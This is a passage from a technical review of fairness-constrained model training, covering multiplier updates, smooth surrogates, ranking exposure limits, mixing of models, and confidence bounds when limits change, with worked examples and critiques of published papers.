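| 6 | 0.173 | 0.340 |
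| 7 | 0.167 | 0.323 |
| 10 | 0.191 | 0.295 |

The correct solution is x = 0.20 with λ = 0.30. The multiplier λ rises past 0.30 in round 3 because unfairness, x, is still above the limit, and λ is still too high when x reaches the limit in round 5. Unfairness therefore falls to 0.167 before rising back toward 0.20. Stopping after round 4 would produce a model that breaks the limit, and stopping after round 7 would give up more accuracy than the limit requires.

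The overshoot eventually disappears in this case because the problem is convex, the measure is smooth and exact, and some model meets the limit. In other cases, any of these conditions can fail.

### Constraining a smooth stand-in

Measures based on positions change only in jumps as scores change, so they give the first update no gradient to follow. Developers therefore constrain a smooth substitute, usually called a surrogate. A model can meet the limit on the surrogate but exceed it on the real measure.

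Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, tested how large the gap between a surrogate and the real measure can be. They trained classifiers on Adult and on law-school records, requiring the lower selection rate to be at least δ times the higher one. The real measure counts a person as 1 if their score is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. One surrogate replaced this step with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The models met the limit when rates were computed with the sigmoid, but the ratio of their actual selection rates fell far short of δ.

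The likely reason is that the networks' scores lie between 0 and 1. If the threshold is 0.5, the sigmoid of the distance from it ranges only from 0.38 to 0.62. Even a model that selected everyone in one group and nobody in the other would have a surrogate ratio of at least 0.61, so any δ up to 0.6 would have no effect. When Khatti and colleagues multiplied the distance by 50 before applying the sigmoid, the ratio they got closely matched the one they set. A steeper curve gives almost no gradient for scores far from the threshold, but they found that this didn't make training harder. These results are for training data, and the paper reports similar ones for test data. They didn't test rankings, where the cutoff for the top ten depends on each user's scores.

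They also claim that if every surrogate value is within γ of 0 or 1, and the surrogate's gap between the groups is at most ε, then the real gap is at most ε + γ. This bound is slightly too low. Suppose a model selects 50% of men, each with a surrogate value of 0.9, and gives the other men 0. It selects 30% of women, each with a value of 1, and gives the other women 0.1. The surrogate averages are 0.45 and 0.37, a gap of 0.08. With γ = 0.1, the bound is 0.18, but the real gap is 0.20. The correct bound is (ε + γ)/(1 − γ), which gives exactly 0.20 here.

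Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, found a way to use the real measure in half of the algorithm. Only the update to the model needs a gradient. The update to the multiplier needs just the measure's value, which a computer can get by counting. Their method therefore uses the surrogate in the first line and the real measure in the second. They describe this as a game between two players with different goals, one choosing the model and the other the multipliers. (Their proof requires a more elaborate multiplier update than the one above.)

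They tested it on Adult with a limit for each of four groups: women, men, Black people and white people. Among people with high incomes, the share of each group that the model identified had to be at least 95% of the share it identified overall. The last two columns give this ratio on test data:

| Method | Test error | Women | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
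| Surrogate in both updates | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Real measure in the multiplier update | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

When both updates used the surrogate, training pushed unfairness well below the limits and lost accuracy unnecessarily. When the multiplier update used the real measure instead, the model lost no accuracy and met the limits almost exactly on the training data. It missed them slightly on new people, as models without a safety margin often do. A recommender could split the updates the same way, using the surrogate to update the model and DP@10 counted from actual lists to update the multiplier.

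### When no single model is stable

Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so the two updates may never settle. The earlier example of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε shows why. With ε = 0.5, the best single answer is x = π/6, where the objective is 0.87, but a multiplier below 1 leads to π/2 and one above 1 leads to 0. The multiplier rises past 1 while x is at π/2 and falls below 1 while x is at 0, so the model keeps jumping between the two. Small gradient steps don't help, because they lead away from π/6 even when they start right beside it.

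Averaging over many rounds works much better. If x is π/2 half the time and 0 the other half, sin x averages 0.5, which meets the limit, and cos x also averages 0.5, which is lower than any single x that meets the limit can achieve. Cotter and colleagues prove more generally that a model drawn at random from all those produced during training nearly meets the limits on average and is nearly as accurate as possible. Song and colleagues' proof for representations relies on a similar freedom to randomize.

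Keeping thousands of networks is impractical, so a small linear programme then picks the best mixture of the saved models. The mixture needs at most one more model than there are limits. Suppose the limit on the gap is 0.05, and training has saved one model with a gap of 0.06 and an error of 12%, and another with a gap of 0.02 and an error of 14%. If both favour the same group, using the first model 75% of the time and the second 25% gives a gap of 0.05 and an error of 12.5%. In the Adult test, which had four limits, the programme reduced 100 saved models to three.

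As with random rankings, the limit then holds only on average over the draws. In the cosine example, every draw of π/2 has twice the permitted unfairness. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) also tests versions that return a single model, but these have no guarantee.

The proof for non-convex problems also assumes that every round finds a nearly best model for the current multipliers. No known method can ensure this for a neural network, so in practice developers take ordinary gradient steps and lose the guarantee. The linear programme is still useful because it uses the measured loss and unfairness of each saved model, regardless of how that model was trained.

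### Noisy measurements

Training usually measures unfairness on a small batch of users. Suppose a batch has 64 women and 64 men, and the model selects half of each group in the long run. The true gap is zero, but the measured gap averages 0.07 because taking the absolute value makes every chance difference positive. With ε = 0.05, the measured violation averages 0.02, so λ keeps rising even though the model treats the groups equally. A developer can avoid this by setting two limits, one on the women's rate minus the men's and one on the reverse, so that chance differences largely cancel over many batches.

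Noise also accumulates in the multiplier, since the plain update adds up every batch's error. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making*, separate the multiplier that acts on the model from a stored value u that changes slowly. If c is the measured violation, then

$$\lambda = \max(0,\ u + \rho c), \qquad u \leftarrow u + \beta(\lambda - u)$$

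where ρ sets how strongly λ reacts to the current batch, and β is the fraction of the distance that u moves towards λ. Suppose u = 2, ρ = 10 and β = 0.2. A batch with a violation of 0.05 gives λ = 2.5 and raises u to 2.1. A batch that is inside the limit by 0.30 gives λ = 0 but lowers u only to 1.6.

Liu and colleagues prove that this method converges for convex problems with linear limits when the measurements are exact. With batches of a fixed size, their general bound leaves some error, and halving it requires a batch four times as large. They make no such claim for neural networks.

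More smoothing can make the result worse. In a test with batches of four and extra noise, a version that also averaged its measurements over time was within tolerance in 54% of the final steps, compared with 100% for the version that didn't. The average reacts too late when the violation changes.

### The fair-ranking experiment

In a direct test on ranking in the same paper, Liu and colleagues generated artificial data with 10,000 training queries and 3,000 test queries, each with 30 items from two groups. They designed the data so that a ranker trained without a limit would be too unequal. They measured soft exposure, which is computed with a smooth formula from the scores rather than from positions. The target for the gap in average soft exposure was 0.012, with a tolerance of 0.003, so a model passed if its gap was at most 0.015. They trained the residual-controlled methods against a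 stricter limit of 0.010 to leave room for noise.

Each method ran for 1,000 steps with five random seeds. The paper reports means and standard deviations, from which the number of failed runs follows:

| Method | NDCG@10 | Soft exposure gap | Runs above 0.015 | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.394 | 0.0189 | 5 of 5 | none |
| Fixed penalty weight | 0.394 | 0.0171 | 5 of 5 | none |
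| Plain multiplier | 0.395 | 0.0183 | 5 of 5 | 1.4 |
| Stored value fully replaced (β = 1) | 0.400 | 0.0120 | 0 of 5 | 31.6 |
| Basic residual control | 0.397 | 0.0144 | 0 of 5 | 15.8 |
| Residual control with all additions | 0.403 | 0.0115 | 0 of 5 | 14.6 |

The residual-controlled methods passed, but neither version in the table got down to the 0.010 limit it trained against. They passed because that limit was a third lower than the one in the test. A margin like this is a sensible precaution, but a stakeholder who had asked for 0.010 would have received a model that exceeded it.

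The plain multiplier probably failed because its steps were too small. Its step size was 0.16 and its violation around 0.008, so each step added about 0.0013 to the multiplier, or 1.3 over the whole run. At that rate, it would have needed more than 10,000 steps to reach 15. With the published settings, basic residual control changes its stored value by about 4.3 times the violation while the limit is active, a step 27 times as large as the plain multiplier's. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from handling noise better. The fixed penalty was reported at only one weight, 300, and a higher weight might have met the limit.

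The limit of 0.015 is looser than it looks. If the soft exposures of the 30 items add up to 1, they average only 0.033. With groups of equal size, a gap of 0.015 means that one group's items get 37% less exposure than the other's, and even the best result in the table means 29% less. Soft exposure can also become more equal without any change in the order of the items, as can the score-based measure of Zhang, Hu and colleagues, and the paper doesn't report the exposure gap based on the items' positions.

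Ranking quality didn't drop when the limit was applied, and with the full method it rose by about 2%. Because the data are artificial, this doesn't predict how much quality a real search engine or shop would lose.

### Limits that no useful model can meet

In the four-item example, no fixed order has an exposure gap below 0.15. If the stakeholder sets ε = 0.10 and the system must show a fixed order, every round adds at least 0.05η to the multiplier λ, so it grows without bound. If λ keeps rising during training while unfairness stays the same, the limit may therefore be unreachable.

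Training can also miss limits that are only just feasible. The guarantee for mixtures in *Two-Player Games* requires multipliers that can grow large enough, and the proof bounds the size they need by roughly the range of the loss divided by the margin by which some model can meet every limit. If the loss has a range of 1 and the margin is 0.05, the bound is 20. With a margin of 0.005 it is 200, which is above the maximum of 100 that Song and colleagues allow. Cotter and colleagues suggest searching, after training, for the smallest violation that any mixture of the saved models can achieve. If that violation is well above zero, the operator can tell the stakeholder before anyone uses the system that the saved models don't meet the limits, though a different training run might do better.

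A model can also meet a limit by selecting hardly anyone, because two selection rates of zero satisfy any ratio limit. This almost certainly happened when Khatti and colleagues trained a model on Adult with two ratio limits of 0.8, one on selection rates and one on a measure they call equal impact. Accuracy was 81.4% with only the first limit, 84.6% with only the second, and 75.7% with both. About 76% of the people in Adult have low incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone is just as accurate as the model with both limits. That model's accuracy for each sex (69.3% for men and 88.8% for women) also almost equals the share of that sex with low incomes. Khatti and colleagues present the result as a success for constraints, because the model met both limits apart from an excess of 0.0008 on equal impact. A further limit that required the model to select a minimum share of people would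 rule out such a result, and the method of Cotter and colleagues can enforce one.

### The case for a fixed penalty weight

With a fixed penalty weight, the objective stays the same throughout training, so there is no multiplier to overshoot or oscillate. Ordinary training software can minimise it without changes. The alternatives offer no guarantee for neural networks, so a developer may reasonably ask what their added complexity achieves.

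Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence on this question in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*. They reviewed recent algorithms and found none with guarantees for the full problem, in which the loss and the limits are both non-convex, can have sharp corners, and are known only from samples. They then used census records to test the algorithms that came closest.

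One experiment predicted whether 17,917 people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000. The average loss for white people and for everyone else could differ by at most 0.005. These are results on validation data from five runs per setting, and the last column is the average amount by which the difference exceeded the limit:

| Method | Loss | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight 0 | 0.406 | 0.020 |
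| Penalty weight 1 | 0.406 | 0.010 |
| Penalty weight 2 | 0.421 | 0.012 |
| Penalty weight 3 | 0.539 | 0.004 |
| Penalty weight 4 | 0.676 | 0.001 |
| Multiplier method with smoothing | 0.447 | 0.007 |
| Switching method | 0.567 | 0.003 |

The switching method trains for accuracy while the measured difference is within a small tolerance, and otherwise trains only for fairness. With a penalty weight of 4, the model learns almost nothing, as its loss is close to that of an untrained network, about 0.7. The loss rises by more than a quarter between weights of 2 and 3, which a stakeholder could not have predicted from the weights alone.

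No method in the table met the limit on average. Some settings of the switching method did, but with a loss of at least 0.626. The limit is also too small to check with this validation set, which has only 1,792 people. If individual losses vary by about 0.5, chance alone shifts the measured difference by more than 0.02.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the penalty, which acted on the groups' accuracy while the limit was on their loss. A second experiment, on records from Virginia with five marital-status groups and a limit of 0.05, applied the penalty and the limit to the same quantity. There the penalty, once its weight was tuned, performed about as well as the three constrained methods, although on test data it eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people.

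The main difficulty is finding the right penalty weight. Kliachkin and colleagues report that results were sensitive to the weight, and Khatti and colleagues found that a heavier penalty sometimes made the law-school model less fair. Multiple penalties also interfere with one another, so adding one can mean retuning the rest. In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, Cotter and colleagues contrast this with a requirement that a classifier find 80% of the relevant cases in India, which means the same thing however many other limits there are.

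Multiplier methods still require trial and error, because developers have to choose step sizes. Kliachkin and colleagues searched over settings for every algorithm, and the full version of residual control has more than ten settings. But the stakeholder's limit stays fixed during that search, so the developer can compare each run with it. With a penalty, the developer also has to search for the weight, which is why Song and colleagues could replace a grid of 25 models with a single run for each limit.

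## Does the guarantee survive when the limit is changed?

A guarantee carries over to every looser limit but not, in general, to a tighter one. A model whose unfairness is at most 0.10 also meets a limit of 0.15, but its training doesn't ensure that it meets a limit of 0.05. Some methods let an operator tighten the limit without retraining and still guarantee a maximum, usually by mixing results whose unfairness is already known. These methods all reduce accuracy or take more computing time. Switching to a stricter level inside a trained network, as Cofair does, gives no such guarantee.

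### Loosening and tightening

A system trained under a stricter limit still complies when the limit is loosened, but it may be less useful than the new limit allows. In the four-item example, a system that must show one fixed order uses ABBA when the limit on the exposure gap is 0.20. If the stakeholder raises the limit to 0.25, ABBA still complies, but ABAB now does too and is 0.7% more useful to the searcher. An operator who keeps the old system gives up that improvement.

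The guarantee holds under a tighter limit only if the model already meets that limit. ABBA has a gap of 0.15, so it also meets a limit of 0.16. Song and colleagues set a limit of 0.30 nats on the Health records, and in two of their settings the estimated leak on test data was 0.17. If that estimate is right, those models already met a limit of 0.20.

The final multiplier λ helps predict the effect of loosening or tightening the limit. In a convex problem, λ = 0 means that the limit does not raise the loss, so loosening it would not help. If λ is above zero, the model is exactly at the limit and would violate a tighter one. Multiplying λ by the amount of tightening gives the minimum increase in loss. In the earlier one-parameter example, λ was 0.30 at a limit of 0.20, so tightening to 0.10 must raise the loss by at least 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.030. The true increase is 0.035. For neural networks,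 λ is only a rough guide.

### Restarting from the old model

Retraining from scratch gives the tighter limit the same standing as the old one, at the full cost of training. An operator can also continue from the old model. The same one-parameter example, with the limit lowered from 0.20 to 0.10, shows that the saved multiplier matters as much as the saved model:

| Round | From scratch | Old model, multiplier reset to 0 | Old model and old multiplier |
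|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.350 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.275 | 0.303 | 0.144 |
| 5 | 0.098 | 0.152 | 0.100 |
| 7 | 0.055 | 0.078 | 0.089 |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.083 | 0.097 |

The entries are the model's unfairness after each round. If the multiplier is reset to zero, training at first gives fairness no weight, so unfairness rises from 0.20 to 0.36 in round 2 and gets below the new limit later than it does when training from scratch. If the model and multiplier are both saved, every error is a quarter as large as when training from scratch, and unfairness stays within 0.02 of the limit from round 4 instead of round 10.

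This is a convex problem with a single parameter. For real networks, the time that Gupta and colleagues saved by adjusting one trained model to a series of penalty weights is encouraging, but they were changing a fixed weight, so no multiplier had to converge. Training may also have left a network in a region with no good model that meets the tighter limit, in which case training from scratch would do better. Either way, the restarted model is a new model, so any earlier test on held-out data does not apply to it.

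### Cofair's theorem

Chen and colleagues offer a different kind of assurance for Cofair's five levels. Their theorem says that if training reaches the minimum of its objective, then for every user u and every level t,

$$\Delta_{DP}^{(t+1)}(u) \le \Delta_{DP}^{(t)}(u)$$

If this were true, an operator could respond to a stricter rule by raising the level, knowing that no user would be treated less fairly.

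The theorem uses Δ_DP(u), the demographic parity difference for a single user u. This quantity is undefined because the demographic parity difference compares the averages of two groups, and a single user belongs to only one of them. The proof starts from the penalty on each user's adversarial loss, then substitutes Δ_DP(u) for that loss as if the two were the same.

Reading the theorem as a claim about each user's adversarial loss doesn't rescue it. The penalty for one user is ln(1 + r), where r is the adversary's certainty about that user's true group at the higher level divided by its certainty at the lower one. Suppose training can choose between two outcomes for a pair of users:

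| | Certainty about Ann | Certainty about Beth | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% → 50% | 90% → 90% | 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39 |
| Trade | 50% → 60% | 90% → 50% | 0.79 + 0.44 = 1.23 |

The trade has the lower penalty, although Ann's gender is now easier to guess. A larger weight on the penalty only increases the trade's advantage. Minimising the penalty can therefore make some users worse off, even when accuracy is ignored. According to the proof, minimising the penalty "implies" the inequality for every user, but a sum over users can fall while one of its terms rises.

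Each user's loss is also a poor measure of fairness. It keeps falling as the adversary assigns more probability to the wrong gender, so a woman to whom it assigns a 95% probability of being a man counts as better protected than one to whom it assigns 50%. If that happened to everyone, reversing the adversary's guesses would reveal nearly all users' genders.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, writing that their analysis assumes an optimal adversary and that results in practice may depend on how the adversarial training goes and on the choice of β and η. Their design makes this assumption harder to satisfy, because one adversary has to serve all five levels without any input indicating which level it is processing.

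In the published test, DP@10 falls from each level to the next, but it also does so without the per-user penalty, so the penalty doesn't explain the order. The paper doesn't report how many users' losses rose between levels. Level 4 is both fairer and slightly more accurate than level 3, so there is no reason to use level 3. An operator who needs DP@10 to be at most 0.22 has to measure the levels to find that level 3 misses the limit at 0.233 and level 4 meets it at 0.202, then measure again after any retraining.

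SoFaiR, Gitiaux and Rangwala's method that hides the last bits of a code, comes closer to a real guarantee. If everyone's code loses the same number of bits, the shorter code is a function of the longer one. By the data processing inequality, it can't contain more information about gender or any other attribute than the longer one does. This argument doesn't require an adversary.

SoFaiR as published doesn't quite guarantee that a stricter setting leaks no more than a looser one, because the network sets the number of hidden bits separately for each person. Suppose a man and a woman have the same 8-bit code, 10110111, and a stricter setting leaves him 5 bits and her 3. Their codes become 10110 and 101, which differ even though the full codes were identical. Using one length for everybody, or computing the length from the visible bits alone, would provide the guarantee, though an operator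 would still have to find out how much each setting leaks.

### Serving two rankers at random

A gap in average exposure is linear in the ranking policy, which makes it possible to reach a new limit with old rankers. Suppose an operator has one ranker with a gap of 0.20 and another with a gap of 0.04. If the system uses the fairer ranker for a share q of page views, the overall gap is at most

$$0.04\,q + 0.20\,(1-q)$$

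Mixing the two rankers with q set to 62.5% gives a gap of 0.10. If the limit later falls to 0.08, the operator raises q to 75% to meet it. If the rankers instead favour opposite groups, their gaps partly cancel, and the 62.5% mixture has a gap of 0.05.

The choice of ranker must not depend on who is searching or for what. If the system used the fairer ranker mainly for queries with few viewers, the sellers' exposure would still be unequal even though the proportions were correct.

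Drawing at random also leaves the realised gap to chance. Over 80 page views, it would typically differ from 0.10 by about 0.009 and be above 0.10 roughly half the time. *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* (Kletti, Renders and Loiseau, 2022) recommends a fixed schedule that spreads the rankings as evenly as possible. A share of 62.5% is five views in eight, so the schedule could be fair, fair, other, fair, fair, other, fair, other. The proportions are then exact after every eighth view.

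Mixing works for some other measures too. DP@10 is a convex function of the groups' shares, so a mixture's DP@10 is at most the weighted average of the values for the levels mixed. By Chen and colleagues' figures, using Cofair's level 2 for 37% of views and level 4 for 63% would keep DP@10 at or below 0.22. Accuracy would be 0.1990, compared with 0.1987 for level 4 alone, so mixing gains almost nothing here.

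A limit on the ratio of exposure between groups needs its own calculation. Group B gets 42.9% less exposure than group A under AABB and 21.0% less under ABBA. Using each order half the time gives a shortfall of 32.7%, slightly more than the 32.0% average of the two shortfalls.

The main drawback of mixing is that accuracy is also a weighted average, and the best policy for a given limit is usually more accurate. With the four items, an operator could reach a gap of 0.20 by mixing AABB with the policy of exactly equal exposure, using the equal policy 43% of the time. This lowers the total by 1.2%, while solving the linear programme for a limit of 0.20 lowers it by only 0.8%.

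Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, prove the corresponding result for a criterion that applies to individual items instead of groups. A policy is φ-fair if, for every k, each item appears in the top k with probability at least φ times the probability that it truly belongs there. Mixing a φ₁-fair policy with a φ₂-fair one gives a policy whose fairness is at least the weighted average of φ₁ and φ₂, and whose usefulness equals the weighted average of theirs.

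The paper's own example shows that the simple mixture can sacrifice merit unnecessarily. Three applicants compete for two equally valuable places. The first certainly has merit 1, and each of the others has merit 1 or 0 with equal probability. The most useful policy always gives the first applicant a place, for an expected total merit of 1.5. A fully fair policy sometimes leaves that applicant out, because both rivals might be just as good, and its expected total is 1.458. To guarantee φ = 6/7, the simple mixture uses the fully fair policy six times in seven, so it loses 6/7 of the difference between the two totals. But a version of the most useful policy that breaks ties at random is already 6/7-fair and loses no expected merit.

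Singh and colleagues ranked sets of 40 real films from a single genre, estimating merit from a tenth of the MovieLens ratings. Going from the most useful ranking to the fully fair one lowered NDCG by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2% under the most extreme settings they tried. The linear programme did better than the mixture, especially for high values of φ.

They also point out that an outsider can hardly verify that a one-time decision was random. A regulator can count how often a shop showed each ranking over a month, but can't tell from one shortlist whether the employer drew it with the promised probability.

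### Solving again when the lists are made

Singh and Joachims' linear programme takes ε as an input, so an operator can solve it again for a new limit with an equally strong guarantee. Each new solution takes computing time. According to Kletti and colleagues, that time grows with the fifth power of the number of items under the standard approach, so doubling the number of items would make it 32 times as long.

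Kletti and colleagues reduce the computation by leaving out the table of positions. They represent each ranking of n items as a point whose n coordinates are the items' exposures. The average exposures that random rankings can achieve form a solid shape with these points as its corners, which they call the expohedron. Checking whether a set of exposures is achievable takes little more than sorting: the exposures must add up to the total of the position weights, and for every k, the k smallest exposures must add up to at least the sum of the k smallest position weights. With four items, no item can therefore get less than 0.43, the weight of last place, and no two items can get less than 0.93 between them.

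The method traces a path from the fairest point, which usually lies inside this shape, to the most useful one, which is a corner. It finds the whole range of best trade-offs in less time than a linear programme needs to find one end of it. An operator can compute the range once for a query and then read off the policy for any limit. Each policy also needs fewer rankings, at most 10 for ten items instead of up to 82.

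Unfairness here means the distance between the items' exposures and a target set for each item, so the method doesn't directly handle a limit on the gap between two groups. *Towards Efficient Pareto-optimal Utility-Fairness between Groups in Repeated Rankings* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to target exposures for groups. It also gives a faster approximation, which follows a path on a sphere around the shape and gets closer to the true range as it uses more points. An approximate policy may be somewhat less useful than the best one, but the operator can calculate its exposures exactly and check them against the limit before using it.

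Solving again has the drawbacks of re-ranking described earlier, and it needs the groups' identities each time, which Cofair doesn't.

### Erasing part of the representation

Limits on what a representation reveals have their own version of mixing. Suppose the system replaces a user's representation z with a constant in a random share r of cases, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The constant reveals nothing, so for the result z′

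$$I(z';u) = (1-r)\,I(z;u), \qquad T' = (1-r)\,T$$

where T is the total variation distance between the two groups. Erasing half the representations halves both. It also halves the largest gap that any later ranker could create, without requiring an adversary to find that gap.

This gives a stronger guarantee than the new number of nats alone would give. For two equal groups, a limit of 0.10 nats caps the gap in average scores at 0.45. Erasing half leaves 0.05 nats, which alone would cap the gap at 0.32. But erasing half also halves the total variation distance, so the true cap is 0.22. To get that cap by retraining, an operator would need a limit of 0.025 nats.

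This makes recommendations much worse, because in half of all cases the recommender has no information about the user and can only show a generic list, such as the most popular items. The operator also has to decide how often to draw. If the system draws again on each visit, anyone who can link three visits by the same user has an 87.5% chance of seeing the real representation at least once, and most of the leak returns. Drawing once per user prevents this, but then half of the users never get personal recommendations.

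*Random Repair*, proposed in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018), reduces the loss of accuracy by using a more informative replacement than a constant. It moves each person's record to a point in a distribution shared by both groups, chosen so that records move as little as possible. A woman whose income is high among women, for example, receives a value that is high in the shared distribution, which preserves much of the information in her record while hiding her group. The classification error is again the weighted average of the errors on repaired and original data.

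The paper proves that the total variation distance is at most 1 − r. The sharper value of (1 − r)T also holds, because the repaired share is the same in both groups. An operator who knows that T is 0.40 can therefore reach 0.10 by repairing 75% of the records, instead of the 90% that the published bound would require. Unlike a constant replacement, this one depends on the person's group, so the system has to know the group of everyone whose record it repairs.

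The same paper explains that moving every record part of the way is much less safe, because most of the protection comes in the last few percent of the movement. Suppose one group's values are spread evenly between 9 and 10 and the other's between −10 and −9. Moving everyone 90% of the way to the common distribution leaves the first group between 0.45 and 1.45 and the second between −1.45 and −0.45. The groups are far closer but still don't overlap, so the total variation distance is still 1 and anyone can tell them apart.

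A later paper, *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (2023), does tie partial repair to this distance. The operator sets a list of tolerances, which give an upper bound on the total variation distance between the repaired groups. Setting them all to zero gives full repair. The bound also depends on how many distinct values the data can take, so a small tolerance may allow a larger distance than the operator expects.

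### Blending fair and unconstrained scores

Some methods blend scores instead of choosing between whole lists. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, start from two predictors: f₁, the most accurate, and f₀, the most accurate one whose scores have the same distribution in every group. They prove that the best compromise is simply

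$$f_\alpha = \sqrt{\alpha}\,f_1 + (1-\sqrt{\alpha})\,f_0$$

The predictor for limit α has exactly a fraction α of the original unfairness, measured by the average squared distance that scores would have to move for the groups to match. Its added squared error is (1 − √α)² times that of f₀, the predictor that removes all of the unfairness. Removing half of the unfairness therefore adds only about 9% as much squared error as removing all of it.

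For a limit on average scores, blending also adds less squared error than random serving. Giving the two predictions equal weight halves the gap between the groups' averages and adds a quarter of the squared error that using f₀ for everyone would add. Using f₀ for a random half of the users also halves the gap but adds half of that error. These results describe exact predictors for the whole population, and predictors estimated from data will miss the chosen fraction of the gap somewhat.

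The guarantee covers scores but not lists. Suppose again that every woman scores film X at 0.9 and film Y at 0.1, and every man does the reverse. The fair version scores both films at 0.5 for everyone. A blend that is 99% fair gives women 0.504 for X and 0.496 for Y, so every woman still sees X first and every man still sees Y first. Showing the fair lists on 99% of page views instead, with ties broken at random, would remove 99% of the difference between women's and men's lists.

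Chzhen and Schreuder use their unfairness measure to bound how far the groups' selection rates can differ from the overall rate at any cutoff. The bound depends on the fourth root of the unfairness, so even if its other terms stayed the same, halving the bound would require cutting the unfairness to a sixteenth of its value.

Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017), in *Matching Code and Law*, propose the same kind of blend as a legal tool. Their parameter θ runs from 0 (the original scores) to 1 (the same score distribution for all groups), and a decision maker can adjust it at any time without changing the model. They suggest choosing θ so that decisions meet the American 80 percent rule, under which a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other group's.

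A value of θ doesn't guarantee that ratio. In the example of the two groups that don't overlap, θ = 0.9 and a cutoff of 0 would select everyone in one group and nobody in the other. The decision maker has to measure the ratio at the current cutoff, and again if the cutoff changes. Zehlike and colleagues warn that the theoretical guarantees for a given θ may not hold in practice when groups are small.

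### Testing more than one model

A confidence bound from held-out data survives a change of limit better than most guarantees do. FRG, the method in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, first computes an upper bound on the gap and then subtracts the limit ε. In the example used earlier, the bound was 0.056 with 90% confidence. That one test supports limits of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, even if the regulator picks the limit after seeing the bound, because whether the bound is correct doesn't depend on the limit. This assumes, as FRG does, that the adversary used to measure the gap is optimal.

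Choosing among several tested models can weaken the guarantee. Suppose an operator tests all five levels of a system like Cofair, each with a 10% risk of a wrong bound, and releases the most accurate level that passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the five bounds is wrong is 41%, and the selection favours levels that passed by luck. FRG avoids this problem by testing only one candidate.

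The simplest correction is to divide the risk among the models. If each of the five bounds has a 2% risk of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10%, however the errors are related. This correction widens the margin. In the same example, the bound rises from 0.056 to 0.067, and restoring the original margin would take about twice as much held-out data.

In return, the operator can switch between the models whenever the limit changes, without another test, because the five bounds all hold at once. The bounds also cover mixtures of models. If tests with a 5% risk each give bounds of 0.20 and 0.04 for two rankers, then using the second for 62.5% of page views keeps the gap at or below 0.10 with 90% confidence. If the proportions change later, the same tests give a bound for the new mixture.

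For a single limit, the operator can test each level at the full 10% risk if the order is fixed in advance. The operator starts with the strictest level, moves on to looser ones and stops at the first failure. The operator then approves an unfair level only if the first truly unfair level in the sequence passes, which happens at most 10% of the time. When the limit changes, a different level may be the first unfair one, so running the sequence again on the same data adds up to another 10% to the risk of a mistake.

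Retraining for each new limit raises the same problem over a longer period, because the operator doesn't know how many models will need testing. One solution is to allow a risk of 5% for the first model, 2.5% for the second, 1.25% for the third and so on, so the total never exceeds 10%. Developers should learn only whether each model passed, and should stop testing on that data once a model passes. If they see the measured gaps and adjust the next model to them, the held-out data has in effect become training data, and the operator needs a fresh sample.
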